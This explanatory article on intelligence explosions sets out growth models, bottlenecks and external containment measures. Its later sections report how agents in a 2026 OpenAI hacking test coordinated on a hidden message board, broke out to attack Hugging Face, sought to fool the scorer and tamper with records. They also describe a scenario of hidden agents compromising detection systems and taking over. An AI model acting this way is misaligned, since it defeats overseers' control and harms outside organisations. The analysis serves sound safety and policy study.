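# Containing runaway AI capability growth with external safeguards

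## Runaway AI growth and the idea of containing it from outside

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do AI research so quickly that years of progress take months or less. The idea dates from the first decades of computing, and it became a practical question when companies began to hand parts of AI research to their own AI systems. External containment means what governments, treaty bodies, auditors or data centre operators could do if such a process began and the company running it could not or would not restrain it.

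### Good's argument

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), predicting an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. He thought that whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

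The version that people still cite is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has three steps:

1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a better machine than any human engineer can.
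3. The better machine does the same in its turn, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good left the repetition in the third step implicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes it explicitly as a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

Good also had to show how people could get from a machine of ordinary human ability to an ultraintelligent one. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that building a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because people can produce human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He offered no real support for this. He also thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely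 than not be built in the twentieth century, which didn't happen. The missed date doesn't affect the logic of his three steps, but it is a reason to be cautious about forecasts in this field. His engineering prediction was better. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network that learned by reinforcement.

Philosophers have attacked the third step hardest. A machine that can design a better machine may still take longer to make each successive improvement. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the wait between catches grows. He adds that fast growth often levels off. For example, world population grew so steeply for much of the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026.

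Thorstad, however, is arguing against the strong claim that growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Much of what he says is compatible with a burst that achieves several years of progress in a few months and then levels off, which could still be far too fast for a legislature to respond to. How fast the loop could run depends on how much extra research labour speeds up progress and how much harder problems slow it down, which economists have tried to model.

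### The present-day version and its vocabulary

Good's account of runaway growth began with a machine that exceeded every human being. Current accounts begin with a system that can do part of a researcher's job. It speeds up the work a little, its successor does a larger part, and so on. Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI systems help with research that produces better AI systems, which then help with the next round, whether humans still do almost everything or nothing at all. The term applies even if the gains fizzle out. By this definition, companies already practise recursive self-improvement in a mild form, which might turn into an intelligence explosion. Evidence of the mild form doesn't by itself show that an explosion is close.

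*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion by its pace, as years of AI advances happening in months or less. Some of the paper's authors are academics, while others work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which have a stake in the answer. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines the explosion as a rapid rise to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so his definition includes an endpoint as well as a pace. He once set the bar at a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The definition by pace is more useful for containment, because an AI system could advance too quickly for regulators to keep up long before it reached that level.

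A present-day AI model is a large artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called model weights. Training sets these weights. Computers repeatedly run the network on examples or practice tasks, measure how far its output falls short, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model anywhere.

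Compute means those chips, or the amount of calculation they perform. That calculation is counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Training a leading model takes a number of FLOP with more than twenty-five digits. Compute appeals to regulators because chips are physical objects, but it is an unreliable measure of what a model can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling roughly threefold each year. If that trend held, developers could train a better model every year under a fixed cap on FLOP.

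Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the strongest internal models of four such companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) for its first Frontier Risk Report.

At the end of 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, but Chan and colleagues judged in September that the productivity gains were not yet large enough to set off an explosion in AI capabilities. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part through AI help. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el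 desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), and METR's estimate had a wide margin of error.

### Safeguards inside and outside the company

In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, on condition that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Both safeguards depend on the machine itself, and Good's argument includes no other if the machine turns out not to be docile.

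Today's internal safeguards developed from that idea. Developers train a system to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, monitor what it does on their own computers, and write policies on when to pause. An external safeguard comes from a party outside both the AI system and its developer, such as a state, a treaty body, an auditor or the operator of a data centre. Both kinds of safeguard can contain the same rule. Ord lists several restrictions on recursive self-improvement, including a speed limit on the gain in capability per month and enforced pauses at certain levels, and notes that a law, an industry code or a company policy could impose each of them. The two kinds differ in who can lift the restriction, since a company can rewrite its own speed limit as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

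Internal safeguards can also fail. In July 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. A few months earlier, METR's Frontier Risk Report had found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the "ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises it. Such a deployment is a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge. A fully rogue AI would be outside anyone's control, possibly running on machines that its developer does not own.

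These findings show that a developer's safeguards can fail while the developer is still relying on them, though neither shows that current systems could resist a determined effort to shut them down. Automating research makes this problem worse because the people who step back from the work lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot faults, and a misaligned system (one whose aims diverge from its developer's) could corrupt the training of its successors.

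Competition is the other reason to consider external safeguards. A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that does not. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the AI industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. At the time, METR was conducting the review of Anthropic that found the doubled pace. Much of that speed-up came before the essay, so it doesn't prove bad faith. But it's hard to see how any one company could deliver the industry-wide slowdown Amodei asked for.

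Better internal safeguards might keep an AI system obedient to its developer, but an obedient superintelligence would give that developer extraordinary power over everyone else. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access to such systems could threaten existing institutions.

External safeguards have drawbacks. Outsiders know less about the technology than the developer, and a halt would delay benefits such as new medical treatments. If Thorstad is right, it might delay them to prevent runaway growth that would never have happened. How much these drawbacks matter depends on the measure. Reporting a few numbers is a small enough burden that a modest probability of runaway growth justifies requiring it, but forcibly shutting down a company's research demands much stronger evidence that such growth is under way.

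### What containment has to do

Containing runaway AI growth from outside involves four tasks: noticing the growth, checking what the developer is doing, stopping the growth if necessary, and making unwilling parties comply. A hypothetical case shows what each task requires.

Suppose a frontier developer lets a new model carry out its research. The model proposes changes to the training method, writes the code and tests the results, and the successful changes go into its successor. Within half a year, this work produces as much progress in a month as the human staff used to make in a year, even though the developer has bought no new chips. Chan and colleagues call this a software-driven intelligence explosion, one that comes from better algorithms, data and code alone while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

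Satellite photographs would show no new buildings during runaway growth, and customers might notice nothing until the next product release. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant systems internally first, and that existing reporting laws either cover this use poorly or don't specify what a company must disclose. They want developers to report indicators such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce. Even insiders may be unsure how much AI is accelerating their work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said AI was speeding up research at his company but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Detecting runaway growth in time therefore probably requires a legal duty to report, people stationed inside the company, or both.

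Now suppose the developer admits the speed-up and promises to hold its automated research to a slower pace. Checking that promise would require verification, the technical and human means by which one party confirms that another is keeping to agreed limits. Inspectors would have to distinguish chips that serve customers from chips that run research, and make sure that no covert project is running elsewhere. Competitors would want to know whether the developer was complying as much as any government would, because their own willingness to slow down may depend on it.

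METR's review of Anthropic was about as cooperative as an outside check can be. Anthropic invited the reviewers, gave them sensitive data and let them interview staff. They concluded that the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, which is a good argument for using outside reviewers. But the work took about eleven weeks, which is a long time when the AI under review might do years of research in months. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason deserves some sympathy, but the redactions left the public to "rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal", in METR's words as quoted by ETV Bharat.

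If the hypothetical developer breaks its promise, someone needs the authority to order a halt and a physical means of carrying it out. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work out in advance, with data centre operators and AI companies, how to pause specific research workloads, which would be less drastic than cutting power to a whole site. They also suggest keeping certain automated research systems on networks with no outside connection, so that neither a thief nor the AI itself could take the model weights. This isolation has to be in place before a halt is needed, because switching off the developer's data centre won't end the process if a copy of the weights is already running on someone else's machines.

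Officials would have little time to decide how to respond to runaway AI growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replays twentieth-century history at ten times its speed. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response to Khrushchev's ultimatum. A government that began drafting its emergency powers only after a warning would be in a similar or worse position.

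Compliance is the hardest of the four tasks. A state can use courts, fines and police against a company on its own soil. But another government might protect the developer, or a rival abroad might continue while the first developer is paused. States could then negotiate an agreement with verification, restrict the supply of chips, or threaten to sabotage the project. One proposal for such threats is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. None of this pressure works in the usual way on a rogue AI, because it is not party to any treaty and holds no licence that a state could revoke.

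Anyone who can compel a developer to stop may be tempted to abuse that power. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that uses a badly designed mechanism to slow research at every company except the one it favours.

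## The feedback loop and how fast it could run

A software-driven intelligence explosion can happen only if each improvement in AI adds research capacity faster than research gets harder. The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation for this balance in 1995 to describe economies in which good ideas become harder to find. AI researchers have since adapted it to a workforce of AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips.

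### The standard model

Chan and colleagues write the equation as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, for instance how much useful work an AI system gets out of each chip, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β were 0, a constant research staff would improve A by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, the same staff would add a fixed amount each year, so the percentage improvement would shrink as A grew.

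Automation changes the picture because better software also supplies more labour. Suppose AI systems can do all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Then E is proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k. Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate climbs as A climbs, so progress accelerates. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate when r is exactly 1, and slows when r is below 1.

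The step from E to kA makes sense if software improvements let a company run more copies of the same researcher. It is harder to justify if they produce a more capable researcher, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one brilliant one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume proportionality in that case too, but call the assumption potentially questionable. Ord says a model like this describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

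The starting workforce of AI researchers would already be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the daily work of 20 million human researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be optimistic.

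### A worked example

Chan and colleagues put numbers into the model using estimates by Ho and Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI, from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Averaging the central estimates for three subfields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

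In this scenario, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. Progress would become ten times faster after eight or nine doublings, which together would take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The tenth doubling would take about 12 days.

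With different values, growth can slow down. If λ = 0.7 and β = 1, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of software quality | Length at λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Total time so far | Length at λ = 0.7, β = 1 | Total time so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 4th | 2 months | 12.5 months | 8.4 months | 25 months |
| 7th | 27 days | 16 months | 16 months | 5.3 years |
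| 10th | 12 days | 18 months | 29 months | 11 years |

The timetable also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Forethought estimates that compute requirements fall threefold a year, which implies a first doubling of about 7.6 months and would lengthen the timetable from 17 months to about 29.

The value of r matters more, and the evidence for it is weak. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Their 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% probability of containing the true value if the model is right, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last is entirely above 1.

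A λ of 1.40 is also odd because Jones's theory normally caps λ at 1, since adding researchers shouldn't make each of them more productive. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, r would be 0.99, and there would be no explosion. The historical data come from years in which companies were buying far more chips as well as hiring, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that the chips made possible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias r upward. Other errors could bias it downward. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. Economists have also tested these equations only on growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether they hold for a workforce that grows a hundredfold.

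### Why generation time matters

Taken literally, the accelerating example has doublings that shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit in before month 19, and a graph of A would rise towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. No one expects infinite software quality, and r must fall below 1 once AI approaches physical limits. But Ord shows that even approaching a vertical asymptote is harder than the standard equation implies.

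Ord begins with a more general equation, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(A), and the curve has a vertical asymptote only if that integral is finite. He calls this the blow-up condition. The function f(A) = A² meets it, but f(A) = A does not and produces ordinary exponential growth.

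The function f(A) = A log A lies between them. It rises faster than A, so the percentage growth rate keeps increasing. But the integral is infinite, so A never reaches an asymptote and grows as an exponential of an exponential. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learn a little from each other. In the standard equation, by contrast, a rising percentage growth rate always leads to an asymptote.

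AI improves in rounds rather than continuously. Someone or something has to design a change, train the successor and put it to work before the next round can begin. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so A stays finite, however large the gains become. A vertical asymptote therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

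Ord uses an example from Ray Solomonoff's 1985 work to show how growth could reach an asymptote. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the doublings instead took 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would have no limit, and there would be no asymptote even if each round brought astronomical gains.

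Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. In his picture of an explosion, growth starts at human speed, accelerates as automation shortens each generation, settles into a much faster exponential once generations can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. This is less dramatic than vertical growth but still unsafe, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

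### What could slow the loop

The worked example leaves out several practical limits. The most serious may be the shortage of compute for experiments, since a million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiments as one of three uses of compute that could hold back progress, along with running the AI researchers and training the final model.

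Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace experiments. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If firms respond to such a change by buying much more compute per researcher, the two are substitutes, and researchers' thinking can replace some experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one replaces the other. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible when r is high enough. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort however many AI researchers there are, so an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

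Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which would favour an explosion. They then assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, so that progress depends on how many near-frontier experiments a firm can run. This gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The data are too limited to settle which estimate is right. There were only 27 observations, and for lack of better information Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm's research compute was always one third of its training compute. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong as a result.

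An intermediate assumption about compute also counts against an explosion. According to an automated forum summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, giving compute a weight of about two thirds in research cuts the effective returns roughly threefold, to below 1.

Even a real bottleneck might allow frighteningly fast progress. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which labour replaces experiments rather poorly. The formula then implies that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress by no more than about 30 times, but near that limit a year's progress would take about twelve days. Researchers might also raise the limit by learning more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can already extrapolate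 some results from very small models to large ones, though nobody knows how well this would work for the discoveries that matter most.

Data could also run short, since Chan and colleagues project that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Training on AI-written text instead is risky. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews evidence of "model collapse", in which successive models trained on their predecessors' output lose variety and get worse. The paper also found that most loops in which a model revises its own work stop improving after a few rounds, and that the revisions can do harm without an outside check.

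Developers can let a model attempt problems in mathematics or programming, check the results automatically, and train it on the successful attempts. Much of AI research suits this method because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. Biology suits it less because checking a result may require a slow laboratory experiment. A feedback loop could therefore make AI much better at improving AI software while its knowledge of other fields lagged behind.

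AI may never be able to do some research tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the standard model because it implies that enough first-year students could outdo a leading AI researcher. His alternative separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that AI gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. Tasks left to humans slow down the rest of the research, by an amount that depends heavily on how many are left. In Tadepalli's formula, with the value he uses for how poorly one task substitutes for another, unlimited AI labour raises research capacity only about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks, but about 370-fold if it can do nine tenths.

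An explosion in this model requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, but it doesn't require full automation. Each has its own r, and both must exceed 1. From recent trends, Tadepalli estimates an r of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the real rate differ by a factor of ten.

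That 49% is probably too high as an overall probability, because the model ignores shortages of compute for experiments and training. The seemingly reassuring capability figure also depends on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord considers time horizons a poor guide to an explosion because they can rise without limit on one kind of computer task while the system still lacks creativity or the ability to keep learning.

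The last limit is training time, since large runs can take three months or more. The tenth doubling in the worked example takes 12 days. At that pace, software quality would double about seven and a half times during a three-month run, so each new model would have to be roughly 180 times better than the last to keep up, which seems very unlikely. Developers could speed up the loop by training an existing model further or by changing its scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, which they can do within seconds. Ord expects these quick gains to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. More efficient training would also shorten the long runs, but the 12-day doubling is still among the least believable numbers in the example.

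### Sceptics and AI researchers

Some critics doubt that the loop exists in any important sense. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper, and that human researchers conceived every major architectural advance from 2023 to 2025. He adds that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6.

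The exam scores are weak evidence, because no model can score above 100% and gains must shrink near the top. Rising costs are consistent with the standard model, which represents them with β. Under this model, progress accelerates only when AI systems supply most of the labour, which they didn't in 2025. El Louadi wrote before AI took over most of the coding at leading companies, but he is still right that no one has seen the full loop run, and every estimate of r comes from research that humans led.

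Zhang and colleagues raise a more theoretical doubt. In the late 1940s John von Neumann proposed that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build ever more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that language models are still below a similar threshold because they can't fully inspect and modify their own workings. This may well be true of a model improving itself in isolation. But an AI company supplies outside tests, new chips and human corrections, so its feedback loop could speed up a great deal without any model crossing the threshold.

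Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* forecasts that AI will become reliable at many tasks it now rarely manages, and far better than people at finding bugs, but that software development as a whole will still face much the same constraints.

AI researchers disagree about whether this feedback loop could produce explosive growth. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on compute and five mentioned limits on data. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral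 student said that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas will be important.

Most interviewees at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics replied that believers are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. Academics face pressures too. One interviewee said that a colleague who raised the subject could be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample wasn't random, so the results are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The interviews do show that people who build these systems take seriously the same bottlenecks that the economists do.

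### How much time outsiders would have

The 17 months in the worked example begin when AI can do all AI research, a point that no company has reached. Even about a year into that period, an outside body could easily miss the acceleration or argue about it for months. Software quality would have risen 16-fold by then, compared with roughly sevenfold at the initial pace, but published estimates of efficiency progress differ tenfold.

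Better measurements would help, but Ord shows that no finite stretch of data can prove whether growth is heading for an asymptote, because the answer depends on what happens later. Monthly gains of 10%, then 20%, then 30% are alarming but compatible with either outcome. He suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, since a shrinking generation time would provide information that growth figures alone don't. The asymptote is only part of what matters to a regulator, because even if r is a little below 1, the arrival of millions of automated researchers could cause a large but temporary burst of progress.

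If the example is roughly right, most of the acceleration comes late. Progress would be about three times as fast as today after twelve and a half months, and ten times as fast less than five months later. If a review as long as METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic began when the pace had tripled, the pace would be about five times today's when it finished, and the company would have changed so much that the findings were out of date. A treaty committee that met every three months would meet once or twice while the pace rose from three to ten times today's, and software quality would rise about another 22-fold in that time.

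## How a fast-growing AI process could escape human control

People could lose control of accelerating AI research in four ways. New systems could arrive faster than anyone can test them. A misaligned system could influence the training of its successors. Copies of a system could end up running on machines that its developer doesn't operate. Or the systems could remain obedient to a small group that uses them to escape the checks on its power.

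### Progress outruns testing and correction

Testing can fall behind AI development even if no AI system resists anyone. This requires that new models have serious faults that tests miss, that finding and fixing a fault takes longer than building the next model, and that the developer keeps going anyway.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 suggests that faults can go uncorrected for a long time. According to CyberScoop, the behaviour behind it had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of such behaviour could take weeks or months. Investigators would have to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. If AI research were accelerating,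 the findings could be out of date by the time they appeared.

People may also have to rely on AI to check AI. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had about 1,300 agent transcripts to go through, many of them millions of tokens long, and gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. They still thought that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

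The rest of society would have even less time to adapt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some defences can't speed up much. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

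There are reasons to expect a less severe mismatch. AI could also speed up safety research, and defenders in computer security could use the same tools as attackers. Chan and colleagues also think AI might far exceed people in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general, which would allow more time to prepare. Most importantly, developers could stop the process as long as the systems don't resist, but they may not know when to do so, and competition gives them a reason to wait.

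### A misaligned system shapes its successors

A misaligned system could make its faults permanent by passing them on to the next model. To do this deliberately, it would need a goal beyond its current task. It would also need access to the data, code or tests used to develop that model, and its changes would have to get past reviewers and survive later training.

AI systems are getting more of that access. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

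In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, describes how this could end in a takeover. In this scenario, agents first establish a hidden deployment inside an AI company and compromise the systems that should detect it. The company keeps supplying chips and building better models, which the hidden agents recruit and try to align with the group's interests. These models make the deployment harder to find. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its work until the agents effectively run it. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same systems.

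Cotra wrote in late August that frontier agents would probably be able to establish such a deployment within six months, by the end of February 2027. The later steps are conjecture. The July attack offers some evidence that separate agents can adopt a common aim, because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. But Cotra concedes that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. Greenblatt (2026) says agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst cases he describes, an agent proposed a malicious change to some software under a misleading description.

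Cotra also wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody has a scale for measuring this, so the number is best read as a sign of how much the transcripts alarmed Cotra, who had studied them.

Like its developer, a misaligned system would have to give a more capable successor a particular aim and make sure the aim lasted, which human researchers don't know how to do reliably. It might fail and produce a successor that is misaligned in some other way. The developer would still have a misaligned system, but this possibility makes a long conspiracy across many generations less likely.

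Faults can also pass from one model to the next by accident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. During that run, agents increasingly cheated in complex ways, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code. Training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. This accidental inheritance seems the more immediate danger. If AI systems also wrote the tests for their successors, a test with a loophole could reward cheating for several generations before a person noticed.

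### Systems leave their operator's machines

To keep running without its developer, an AI system would have to break out of its restricted environment and obtain a copy of its own weights. It would then have to find chips to run on and keep using them, either by paying or by avoiding notice. The Hugging Face incident is the main real-world evidence about this route, and it mostly concerns the first step, breaking out.

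OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test set, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. ExploitGym estimates that the intended method can't work for about 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation and were told to use only the specified flaw.

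About 1,200 of these agents found an unauthorised message board that one of them had set up, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the activity to an unreleased research model and most or all of the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's technical report, which CyberScoop quotes, calls the incident the first known case of a collective of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

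METR and Redwood Research's investigators concluded that the main motive was to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. They expected an automated scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag.

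The agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. Some withdrew for this reason, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part.

The group's projects could also outlast any one agent. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Days before, OpenAI had wiped an earlier board when it rebuilt the software that hosted it, and the new agents soon made another. Shutting down individual agents may therefore not end a misaligned project if other agents have the same tendencies and can find the notes.

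However, the agents did not keep running on their own outside OpenAI. Early on 12 July many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something external shut them down. The attack faded, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any copy of the model running elsewhere.

The incident wasn't recursive self-improvement either. The agents built and shared better tools, but they were taking a test, which doesn't change a model's weights. OpenAI's account doesn't describe any attempt to train a successor.

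The independent evidence is also incomplete. OpenAI says that between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The investigators had agreed to study events only up to 13 July, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened after that. The investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

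These agents lacked many of the protections that OpenAI gives its customers' systems. OpenAI later found in tests that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. This is OpenAI's own measurement, but it suggests that the July conditions were unusually permissive. It is less reassuring about an intelligence explosion, because automated research would take place inside the company, where the protections were missing. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and paused some training. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

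Other organisations had related problems in 2026. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests. The problem is evidently not confined to one company, although these incidents also arose from tests of hacking ability, which encourage agents to look for ways into computer systems.

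### Evidence on self-replication

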